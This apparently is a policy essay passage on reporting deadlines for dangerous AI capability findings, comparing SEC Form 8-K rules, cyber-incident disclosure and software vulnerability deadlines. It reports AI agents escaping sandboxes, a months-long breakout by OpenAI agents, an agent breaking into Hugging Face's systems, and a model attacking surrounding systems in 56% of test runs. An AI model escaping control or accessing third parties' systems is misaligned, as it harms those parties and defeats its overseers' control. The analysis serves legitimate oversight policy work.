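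OpenAI's definition doesn't require injury, and the word "could" would bring in some near misses. The definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but not an agent that escaped onto the internet and did nothing there, or one that destroyed a third party's data without compromising its confidentiality. It also wouldn't cover the Astra finding, because a test score isn't conduct towards a third party.

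SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that doesn't monitor its models may never start the clock. Constantin reports that a months-long breakout by OpenAI's agents preceded the hack. An earlier trigger could have produced an earlier warning, but only if OpenAI had noticed the breakout.

Some observers were suspicious of OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cites an expert's view that the request might help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors would find the new requirements harder to afford. OpenAI said that its stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The concern is fair for mandatory monitoring and security, but it applies much less to a wider trigger for reports, since it costs little to tell a state office about a break-in that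 the company is already investigating.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The 72 hours would have started when the developer learned of the incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. The break-in would probably have qualified, although OpenAI could have disputed whether it "demonstrably" increased the risk of something as severe as mass casualties.

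### Anthropic and the factor of two

Anthropic's case concerns a quantity that rose gradually, so there was no single event to report. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because a company whose models help build their successors may progress faster than people can check the results. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, meaning that a single year would bring the gains that normally take two (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects such a doubling.

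Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the original speed-up in 2025, but thought AI had been a key factor in maintaining the faster pace.

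Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from the figures in it that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

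METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. It did not accuse Anthropic of concealing a clear crossing. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

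Anthropic's own statements changed between 26 October and 10 November, mostly in documents for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to describe its risks in a prospectus:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
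- On 9 November, it stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.
- On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall direction. Anthropic relies on expectations because much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished, so a company that waits for those scores will make its safety decisions late.

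Outsiders can't check an expectation as easily as a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It redacted some of its forecasts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even the measurements leave plenty of room for disagreement, since METR's benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions about task difficulty. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold already looked crossed.

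The choice of trigger would have shifted the start of the clock by about three months. A trigger based on a plausible crossing would have started it by 14 August, the date of the risk report, because Anthropic had by then written that exceeding a factor of two was plausible. A forecast trigger would have started it by 2 November, and a formal determination by 10 November, 88 days after the risk report. A trigger that required an observed crossing might still not have started it.

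Waiting for a first alarming test result would not have worked well either. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for this risk had saturated, meaning that models scored too highly for the tests to distinguish between them. A saturated test can't give a new warning, so a rule has to allow for other evidence, such as trends across models and staff judgement.

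### The cost of too many reports

Early triggers produce more false alarms, which can do harm even if each report is easy to file. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a 2007 paper on banks' duty to report suspected money laundering. In the model, a bank has imperfect evidence about whether a transaction is laundering, and the government cannot see that evidence. The government uses the bank's reports to decide what to investigate. It fines the bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one.

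As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by reporting transactions that are less and less suspicious. Past a certain point, the extra reports make it harder to find the important ones. A bank that reports every transaction is no more helpful than one that reports none, because investigators have to search through everything themselves.

Takáts found that the American evidence was consistent with the model. Fines increased, especially after the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, and banks filed many more reports. Yet money-laundering prosecutions fell, although there was no sign that laundering had declined. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since federal investigators also turned towards terrorism after 2001, which could have reduced prosecutions by itself. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, to discourage banks from reporting transactions they thought were probably innocent.

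As in the model, AI laws penalise missing reports but not unnecessary ones. However, there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of banks. Developers can also attach their test results and state how confident they are, which gives the government much more of the information that Takáts's bank could not pass on. California's immediate problem is too few reports. Over-reporting would be a bigger concern under a vague trigger with large daily fines. A fee per report seems a poor remedy when the aim is to hear about rare and severe dangers.

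A more practical objection is that a regulator would get more reports than it could handle if developers had to report every sandbox escape. A sandbox is a closed environment for testing software, and developers often test models in one to find out whether they will try to escape. On one reading of the July FRONTIER text, any model that escapes has evaded its developer's control, so the developer would have 72 hours to report it. Escapes may be common, since it is very hard to make a networked environment completely secure.

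How serious this would be depends partly on what counts as one incident. In OpenAI's test with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs. If each attempt counted separately, a thousand runs would produce 560 reports of one finding about one model. A single report per model and type of behaviour would contain the same information. Developers could list minor escapes in a periodic summary and promptly report only those that reached someone else's systems or defeated a barrier the developer relied on for safety.

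Officials would still need a way to sort what they received. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) includes the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. A strict trigger can reduce this work, but only by leaving it to the developer, which has an interest in the outcome.

### A trigger that is hard to postpone

The best compromise is probably to require a report once a developer has substantial reason to think that a model *may* meet a threshold for severe harm, even if it isn't yet sure. Requiring near certainty would exclude early warnings, and the limit to severe harm already excludes most trivial results.

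The clock should start when the developer's staff know of a finding, even if its board has not yet made a decision about it. HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, offers useful wording. Under its rules, an organisation is treated as having discovered a data breach on the first day that any of its staff knows of it, or would have known by exercising reasonable diligence. An equivalent rule for AI would cover anyone responsible for testing, safety or security. A company could not gain time by keeping bad news from its executives, and the diligence requirement would make it risky to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities.

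Developers need some time to check a surprising result, because many will turn out to be errors in the test. A rule could allow a fixed period for this, perhaps ten working days, after which the clock starts unless the developer has ruled out the danger and recorded why. The developer would then gain nothing by postponing the repeat test. If an uplift study took longer than that, the developer would have to report that it did not yet know the answer. OpenAI said this about Astra within a day.

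A formal determination should also start the clock if nothing else has. So should a forecast that the developer takes seriously enough to publish to investors or use in a safety decision. Private speculation should not, or companies will stop forecasting. For incidents, unauthorised access to a third party's systems should start the clock even without any injury.

Finally, a developer should be able to withdraw a good-faith report without penalty. If Anthropic had reported in August, the report might well have been a false alarm, as most of the researchers who looked at the evidence for July suspected. The government would have spent some time reading a short notice about an estimate of 1.97, but it would have had almost three more months to ask what happens when the estimate reaches 2.

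## How fast to tell overseers, on the evidence from securities filings

Securities filings provide two decades of evidence on short disclosure deadlines. Since 2004, most American public companies have had four business days to report significant events on Form 8-K, and researchers have studied hundreds of thousands of these filings. The studies are good evidence on whether companies can meet a short deadline and how they try to get around it, but weaker evidence on whether faster reporting prevents harm, because they mostly measure how investors react.

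### How Form 8-K works

A US public company publishes an annual report and three quarterly reports, and uses Form 8-K to report important events in between. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, lists the events that require a Form 8-K. These include bankruptcy, a major new contract, a change of auditor, the departure of a director, and a decision that investors should no longer rely on past accounts. A company may also report anything else it considers important under an item called "Other Events", which has no deadline.

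A company must file most Form 8-K items within four business days of the event. FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Form 8-K* points out that when the event happens on a Tuesday or later in the week, the company can also use the weekend to prepare. For example, it has six days to report a Tuesday event, because the filing is due the following Monday. Foreign companies that file their annual reports on different forms are exempt from the deadline.

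The company files the form in a public database, so investors learn of the event at about the same time as the SEC. A report to an AI overseer could instead stay confidential.

The first filing doesn't have to be complete. If a company decides to close a factory, for example, it may have to report the decision before it can estimate the cost. It must then amend the filing within four business days of making an estimate.

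Lateness and deception have different consequences. A company that files late can lose the right to use a short registration form, which slows its fundraising. If it knowingly or recklessly misleads investors, the SEC and the investors themselves can sue it for fraud. FindLaw's *SEC Accelerates and Expands Reporting of Significant Events on Form 8-K* describes a limited safe harbour for seven items, most of which call for a quick judgement about whether something is important. A company that misses the deadline for one of these items does not commit fraud merely by being late, and it keeps its right to the short form, but the safe harbour does not protect false statements.

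### The 2004 reform

Companies could once wait up to about 40 days to file a Form 8-K, because it was originally due ten days after the end of the month in which the event occurred (Lerman and Livnat, 2008, *The New Form 8-K Disclosures*). In the late 1980s the SEC shortened this to between five and fifteen days, depending on the event. In 2002, amid a series of accounting scandals, it proposed two business days. It received 85 letters in response, many with objections that this was too short, and settled on four. The new deadline took effect on 23 August 2004, along with eight new mandatory items.

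Some lawyers expected the reform to backfire. Lerman and Livnat cite one who predicted that companies would write worse reports in less time, and that investors would get less from each report because there would be so many.

Most companies met the new deadline. Of about 125,000 filings from 2005 and 2006, nearly 95% arrived within four business days of the event. In a sample from 1993, a quarter of filings had missed the older, longer deadlines. The shorter deadline doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Congress had also passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made companies much more nervous about their disclosures. The 95% figure also relies on event dates that the companies reported themselves. Still, the record suggests that large companies can report within a few days.

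Nearly a third of the filings under mandatory items arrived on the last permitted day. Some of those companies probably needed all four days, but others seem to have treated the deadline as a target. A regulator that allows 15 days should therefore expect many reports on day 15.

Investors also seem to have learned something new from the filings. Over the three days around a filing, they traded 56% more shares than normal, and share prices were about two and a half times as volatile as usual. Lerman and Livnat found unusual trading for every type of event, including the newly added ones. Bankruptcies had the largest effect on prices. Shares fell an average of 12% around the filing and another 15% over the next 30 days, so investors apparently took weeks to work out what the news meant.

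Quarterly and annual reports remained useful. Lerman and Livnat studied about 350,000 8-K filings and 275,000 periodic reports from 1994 to 2007 and found that investors reacted more strongly to periodic reports after the reform than before it. They suggest that an 8-K alerts investors to an event and the later report helps them understand its effects, though other changes in the market could also explain the increase. In partial contrast, *The Disappearing Earnings Announcement Premium* reports that the extra return shares earned around earnings announcements was 0.36 percentage points lower after 2004, possibly because faster 8-Ks had already given investors some of the news.

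Lerman and Livnat left amended filings out of their sample, so their study can't show whether companies made more mistakes when they had less time. This is the main gap in the evidence for anyone designing an AI deadline, because a capability finding is much easier to get wrong than the date a director resigned.

### What companies do with the time

During the four days, people inside the company know something that most investors do not. *The 8-K Trading Gap* (Cohen, Jackson and Mitts, 2015) covers 15,419 filings for which insiders, such as directors and executives, traded the company's shares between the event and the filing. According to Cydney Posner, a lawyer who summarised the study, these insiders made almost 43,000 transactions between 2004 and 2014.

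The average trade beat the market by 42 basis points, or $420 on a trade of $100,000. Insiders' purchases on the open market, which are rare during the gap, beat the market by 163 basis points. Insiders also guessed the direction of the price change correctly more than half the time.

Insiders might profit simply because they are good investors, so Cohen and colleagues also calculated what anyone would have earned by buying shares on the day a company signed an important agreement and selling just before it announced the agreement. The return was 35.4 basis points, which suggests that the information itself was valuable. Cohen and colleagues did not consider whether any of the insiders' trades were illegal, according to Columbia Law School's *Public Company Insiders Regularly Profit by Trading on Information*.

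The National Law Review described a bill that would have made companies adopt policies to prevent such trading. The bill would still have left a loophole. *8-K Gap*, a law firm's note on the study, points out that an executive could delay signing an agreement that was certain to go ahead and so have more time to trade before the four days began.

A dangerous capability finding would create the same temptation. Staff, outside testers or officials who learned that a model could break into well-protected systems might sell shares in the developer, or bet against companies that use vulnerable software. A disclosure rule should bar everyone who knows of a finding from trading on it until it is public, and publishing it sooner would leave less time for anyone who ignored the ban to trade.

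Companies also time their filings within the deadline. Segal and Segal (2016), in *Are managers strategic in reporting non-earnings news?*, studied 167,470 filings by 5,685 public companies from 2005 to 2013. They excluded earnings announcements, whose dates investors usually know in advance, and rated the remaining news by counting positive and negative words. Public companies were more likely to file bad news after the market closed, including on the last trading day of the week. Companies without traded shares generally did not do this, so concern about the share price is a plausible motive.

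Some companies also paired bad news with good. When a filing combined mandatory bad news with a voluntary disclosure, the voluntary part was positive in 48.2% of cases for public companies and 43.8% for others. This difference is small, and word counts are a crude measure of news. The timing doesn't seem to have helped, since share prices fell just as far whenever the company filed.

An AI overseer with a competent duty officer has little reason to worry about a report that arrives on a Friday night. It has more reason to worry that a developer might mention a dangerous finding on page 180 of a long document that mostly describes successful safety tests. A separate form for findings would make this much harder.

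The most serious kind of gaming is to withhold bad news altogether for a while. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) tested for this indirectly. If managers release good news at once but let bad news accumulate, share prices should move more on bad news than on good. They found that prices did, and concluded that managers on average delay bad news. *The Effect of News*, an academic review of their article, explains that they used announcements of dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts. The difference shrank after the SEC introduced Regulation Fair Disclosure, which stops companies from giving important information to favoured investors and analysts first. That fits the theory, since managers could no longer leak good news so easily.

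The study can't show when any particular manager learned of a problem, and investors may react more to bad news for other reasons. But Lerman and Livnat, using another method, similarly found that companies filed good news sooner than bad news. They counted a filing as good news if the share price rose by more than 5% around it and as bad news if it fell by more than 5%. The pattern held both before and after 2004, so the shorter deadline did not end it, though it limited how long companies could wait.

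A capability finding can be good or bad news for a developer. News that a model is extraordinarily good at hacking may delay its release, but it also advertises the model to customers who want security work done. News that the developer's safeguards have failed is just bad. A developer might therefore be quick to announce a capability but slow to admit that it can't contain that capability, so an overseer shouldn't assume that a developer who promptly reports capabilities will also promptly report failed safeguards.

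### Cyberattacks and Item 1.05

Most 8-K items concern events with a clear date. A cyberattack is more like a capability finding, because a company may spend weeks working out how bad it is. The SEC adopted an item for cyberattacks, Item 1.05, in July 2023, and most public companies had to comply from that December.

The item applies to "material" cybersecurity incidents, roughly those that a reasonable investor would consider important. The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its actual or likely effect on the business. It must do so within four business days of determining that the incident is material, as DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025) explains. It must make that determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, a phrase that leaves plenty of room for argument.

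The four-day deadline excludes the time a company reasonably spends assessing materiality, so a company can report weeks after discovering an intrusion and still comply. Two early filings came after very different delays. Microsoft detected an intrusion into its email on 12 January 2024 and reported it a week later. Hewlett Packard Enterprise learned on 12 December 2023 that hackers, probably from the same Russian group, had entered its email system, and filed 43 days later, on 24 January.

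Both companies reported their intrusions under Item 1.05, which is for material incidents, although neither had concluded that its intrusion was material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who led the SEC division responsible for company filings, advised companies to use the voluntary "Other Events" item when they had not yet decided whether an incident was material. If they later decided that it was, they should file again under Item 1.05 within four business days. Using Item 1.05 for undecided cases might lead investors to assume that every attack reported there was serious. An AI reporting form could avoid the same confusion by asking the developer to state whether a model *may* meet or *does* meet a danger threshold.

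#### Penalties for misleading investors

In October 2024 the SEC fined four companies for misleading investors about how the 2020 SolarWinds hack, in which attackers hid malicious code in an update to widely used software, had affected them. Unisys paid $4 million, and Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast each paid about $1 million. Unisys described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it already knew of two intrusions. Avaya told investors that the attackers had accessed a limited number of emails, but didn't mention that they had also accessed at least 145 files.

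These cases concerned events before Item 1.05 existed, and the SEC brought them under older rules. They show that an incomplete account can be as misleading as a false one.

The SEC was less successful against SolarWinds itself, which had reported the hack on Form 8-K within two days of learning about it. The SEC argued that this filing was misleading, but in July 2024 a federal judge dismissed that part of the case, partly because the company was still early in its investigation when it filed. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. That outcome is encouraging for developers who worry that a quick first report will count against them if it turns out to be wrong.

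#### Delay for national security

The US Attorney General can postpone a filing under Item 1.05 by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by another 30. In extraordinary cases involving national security, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days, for a maximum of 120.

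In the best-known example, AT&T learned on 19 April 2024 that a hacker claimed to have copied its call records, which turned out to cover nearly all of its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays on 9 May and 5 June, and AT&T told the public on 12 July, 84 days after it first heard of the theft. AT&T was working with law enforcement during that time, so the authorities had months to act before the public knew. However, its customers also spent those months unaware that someone had their records.

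#### The campaign for repeal

Banking and securities industry groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to repeal Item 1.05. According to DLA Piper, they argued that public filings conflict with confidential reports meant to protect critical infrastructure and warn potential victims. They also complained that the procedure for delay is too narrow and complex, that it interferes with investigations, and that the rule has confused the market. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had already raised similar concerns.

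Another complaint is that criminals can exploit the deadline. In November 2023 the ransomware gang ALPHV said it had stolen data from MeridianLink, which makes software for lenders. When the company did not pay, the gang reported it to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack. The report had no legal force because the rule had not yet taken effect, but it showed how an attacker could use a public deadline to pressure a victim. Someone who stole a model's weights could try to pressure its developer in the same way.

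The petitioners have a reasonable case against some public filings. Their arguments are much weaker against a confidential report to an overseer, which would not tip off attackers or alarm the market. They cite the value of confidential reporting as a reason for repeal.

The rule seems to have survived so far. *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update*, an anonymous online guide, still lists the four-day deadline among companies' current duties. Enforcement may matter as much as the rule's wording. RANE, a risk intelligence firm, warns that some companies may spend less on cybersecurity if the SEC relaxes its oversight.

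### Material to investors, dangerous to the public

Materiality would be a poor test for capability findings because it measures importance to the company's investors. In 1988 the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely it is and how much it would affect the company. Harm to everyone else counts only if it also affects the company, for example through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

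If a company is very large, an enormous danger can look minor when measured by its expected cost to investors. Suppose tests show a 1% chance that a model will contribute to an attack causing $1 billion in damage, the level at which California's SB 53 calls a risk catastrophic. If the company is worth $1 trillion and would have to pay for all of the damage, the expected cost to investors is $10 million, or 0.001% of the company's value. A careful investor could reasonably ignore a risk that the people who might suffer the attack could not.

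The two standards also lead to different results in individual cases:

| Event | Important to investors? | Dangerous to the public? | Must the developer file a Form 8-K? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finance chief resigns | Often | No | Yes, within four business days |
| Someone steals a model's weights | Probably | Depends on the model | Yes, if the company decides that the theft is material |
| The company's agent breaks into another firm's systems | Perhaps | Yes | No item clearly applies |
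| Tests show that an unreleased model could help a novice make a biological weapon | Perhaps | Yes | No item applies |

Item 1.05 covers attacks that endanger a company's own systems or data. In the July 2026 break-in, it would have applied more naturally to Hugging Face than to OpenAI if Hugging Face had been a public company.

US law has no general rule that a public company must disclose all material information at once. If no 8-K item covers a material finding, the company can usually wait for its next quarterly report, as long as it doesn't mislead investors in the meantime. A company whose shares are not publicly traded may not have to file at all, and OpenAI was still private when it made its finding about Astra. Parekh (2026) notes in a newsletter post, *AI*, that SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026 and that OpenAI may follow in 2027. More developers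 will then be subject to Form 8-K, but none of the form's present items will require them to report a capability finding.

### What Anthropic told investors

At least one AI developer, Anthropic, has disclosed a dangerous capability finding in a securities filing, the first version of its prospectus (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reported that the company warned its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity". According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), six of the filing's nine risk factors on safety concerned the AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour and self-improvement.

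Most of this was a general warning about what might happen. Companies list many risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list is weak evidence of what a company's tests have found. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment issues as ordinary problems.

The amendments were more informative. In one, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research and removed its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only the company's safety publications could easily have missed the news.

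Anthropic had earlier admitted that it noticed an acceleration too late, which was the sort of correction Unisys had failed to make. Anthropic did not explain why it revised the wording, but the law gives companies a strong reason to make such revisions, because investors can sue if a prospectus is misleading when the shares go on sale.

That pressure is strongest just before a sale. Anthropic produced three versions of the passage in 15 days, but after it listed in November, it had the duties of an ordinary public company. If it now decided that a model had crossed a different danger threshold, it could probably wait for a quarterly report to tell investors, and it would have to include the finding only if it was material to them. Securities law happened to bring out one important finding, but it can't replace a rule that requires companies to disclose dangerous capabilities.

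### A deadline for capability findings

The evidence from Form 8-K supports a deadline of a few days for the first notice. Companies met a four-day deadline about 95% of the time, even though their filings were public and an error could mislead the whole market. A confidential notice to an overseer should be easier to write. The developer need only state what it knows so far, how sure it is and what it is still checking.

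Three calendar days seems reasonable for most findings, with 24 hours if someone could be in immediate danger. Calendar days are better than business days because a danger can continue over the weekend. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of Thursday 6 August 2026. A deadline of four business days would have ended on Wednesday 12 August, and one of three calendar days on Sunday 9 August. OpenAI published its notice on the Friday, so it could have met either deadline.

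No study shows that three days prevents more harm than two or seven. The choice depends on how much time overseers need to respond and how much developers need to write something useful. It also assumes the developer has already had its ten or so working days to rule out a faulty test.

An AI rule should also include the duty to amend. Under Item 1.05, a company that does not yet know something the form asks for must say so, then file an amendment within four business days of determining the answer. A company can therefore delay the amendment by being slow to reach an answer, just as it can delay the original filing. To limit this delay, an AI rule should also require updates on fixed dates, perhaps every two weeks until the developer has settled the question. On that schedule, an overseer would have received at least one update on Astra in the 25 days between OpenAI's first notice and its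 fuller results.

For seven 8-K items, the SEC's safe harbour is lenient about late reports because companies have to make difficult judgements quickly. A rule on dangerous capabilities is mainly meant to prevent late reports, so its safe harbour should be strict about the deadline and lenient about honest mistakes in what the developer reports. The judge in the SolarWinds case was lenient about mistakes of this kind.

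Finally, a limited power to delay public disclosure is worth copying. Under Item 1.05, the company can't grant itself a delay, each extension has a fixed length, and the total delay is capped. An AI rule could give this power to a senior official who is not responsible for promoting the industry. The power should not allow any delay in notifying the overseer. AT&T's customers waited 84 days to hear that their call records had been stolen. There may have been good reasons for that delay, but they would not have justified a delay in telling the FBI.

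## How long to wait before telling the public, on the evidence from software flaws

An overseer can learn of a finding within days, but a public notice also reaches anyone who might misuse the model. Keeping a software flaw secret is also risky, because a maker under no pressure to fix it may take months or never do so.

The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company or volunteer project that maintains the software. The vendor confirms the flaw and releases a patch, an update that removes it. The finder then publishes the details, often after giving users time to install the patch. Many finders set a deadline at the start and publish on that date even if no patch exists.

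### The usual deadlines

The best-known deadlines range from about six weeks to four months. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates between vendors and the people who find flaws, publishes after 45 days with or without a patch. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets it move the date if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is especially serious or trivial, or if the repair means changing an established standard. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, used to allow 180 days and now allows 120.

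Google Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw. If the vendor releases a patch in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a patch released on day 47, which leads to publication on day 77. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes the details on day 90, unless the vendor has promised a patch within the next 14 days, in which case the team publishes them on day 120.

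The waiting period is shorter once attackers are using the flaw, because secrecy then mostly keeps users from protecting themselves. Project Zero then allows seven days instead of 90. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a firm that tracks which flaws attackers use, shortens the wait from 120 days to seven and rules out extensions.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing that a flaw exists long before publishing its details. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would name the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date of the deadline (Willis, 2025). The aim was to help companies that build on other companies' components. A chip maker may have a fix ready well before the phone makers that use its chips put the fix into their phones, and the early notice lets the phone makers know to ask for it.

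Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The notice is the closest precedent for publishing the fact of a dangerous capability while withholding the method. But attackers learn little from it partly because everyone already assumes that complex software has flaws. Far fewer people assume that a particular model can help a novice make a weapon, so misusers would learn more from the bare fact that it can.

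Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital components to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

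These reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and both can keep them confidential. The manufacturer must separately tell affected users about the problem and how to protect themselves. The Act has two weaknesses that an AI rule could easily copy. A flaw that a company's own testers find, and that nobody has yet exploited, doesn't trigger a reporting deadline. The deadline for the final report on a flaw is counted from the remedy, so a manufacturer that never produces a remedy never faces that deadline.

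### Why a vendor left alone patches too late

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) makes the standard economic argument for deadlines. In its model, a vendor decides when to release a patch, and a "social planner" (a body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC) decides how long to keep the flaw secret. A slower patch costs the vendor less to make. But users lose money while they wait, because some attackers find the flaw themselves, and users lose more after publication, when many more attackers know about it.

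The planner cares about all of these costs. Most of the harm from a hacked computer falls on the computer's owner, so the vendor cares about its own costs but only some of its users' losses, and therefore waits too long.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much longer a vendor will take to patch a flaw when it bears only part of its users' losses. Suppose a patch that takes *t* days costs the vendor *A*/*t*, and users lose *D* for each day they wait. The total cost is *A*/*t* + *Dt*, which is lowest when *t* = √(*A*/*D*). If the vendor bears only a quarter of its users' losses, it will minimise *A*/*t* + *Dt*/4 instead by taking √(4*A*/*D*) days, which is twice as long. If the best time for society is 40 days, the vendor will take 80.

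Suppose the planner promises to publish the flaw on day 40. If publication would make users' daily losses four times as large, the vendor's quarter share from then on would equal the whole of the original daily loss, so finishing on time would be in the vendor's interest. If publication would only double the losses, the vendor would finish on about day 57 with or without the deadline. Users would then be exposed for 17 days to attackers who had read the details, and the planner would have done better to wait until day 57.

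In the full model, too, neither instant publication nor permanent secrecy is best. Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer secret period does not always produce a better patch. The planner can publish sooner if some users have a workaround, such as switching off the affected feature.

AI developers have a similar incentive to be slow. Stronger safeguards cost them money and may delay a release, while most of the harm from misuse would fall on other people.

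### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

Publishing a flaw seems to make vendors patch it sooner. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, and found that vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were faster than makers of closed software. Vendors might have hurried to fix some of the flaws that became public early even without publication, so the true effect could be smaller.

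Project Zero's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade before adopting deadlines. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to the project's FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025). By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline and had published only 95 of them without a patch. One vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the regularity of its security updates.

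Since February 2015, when Project Zero added a 14-day grace period to its 90-day deadline, vendors have fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. About one patch in eight therefore came in the last two weeks allowed. Many companies similarly file Form 8-K on the last permitted day.

Repairs also became faster on average. Schoen (2022) analysed the flaws that Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021. According to the summary that Schneier quotes in *Vendors are Fixing Security Flaws Faster*, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. SoS-VO's *Vulnerabilities Found by Google Researchers in 2021 Got Patched on Average* gives averages of 67 days for 2019 and 54 for 2020, so most of the improvement had come by 2020. Only one flaw missed its final deadline in 2021.

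These figures have no control group, so vendors might have become faster without deadlines. Vendors may also have taken time away from other repairs. Google Project Zero acknowledges that some put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. The Zero Day Initiative says that cutting its deadline from 180 days to 120 helped reduce repair times, but it too is judging its own policy. The evidence is fairly good that deadlines speed up the repairs they apply to, but weaker that they make software safer overall.

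Google extended the deadline in only ten of 2,103 cases. The longest wait was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, a set of flaws in the design of computer processors. Nobody could replace all the affected chips, so chip makers, operating-system developers and cloud companies had to build partial defences in software. News of the flaws leaked shortly before the embargo was due to end. A dangerous capability is more like Spectre than like an ordinary bug, because many organisations have to defend against something that none of them can remove.

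### What publication does to attacks

Publication could still do more harm than good if it helps attackers more than defenders. To measure this, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, set up to attract attacks. They counted attacks on 328 randomly chosen known flaws during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Attackers used only 44 of the flaws.

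In a simple comparison with flaws that stayed secret, publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48. But in a regression that allowed for permanent differences between flaws, publication added only 0.11 attacks, and patches appeared to add 0.17. The estimated effect of patches changed sign with the method, so the exact numbers deserve little trust.

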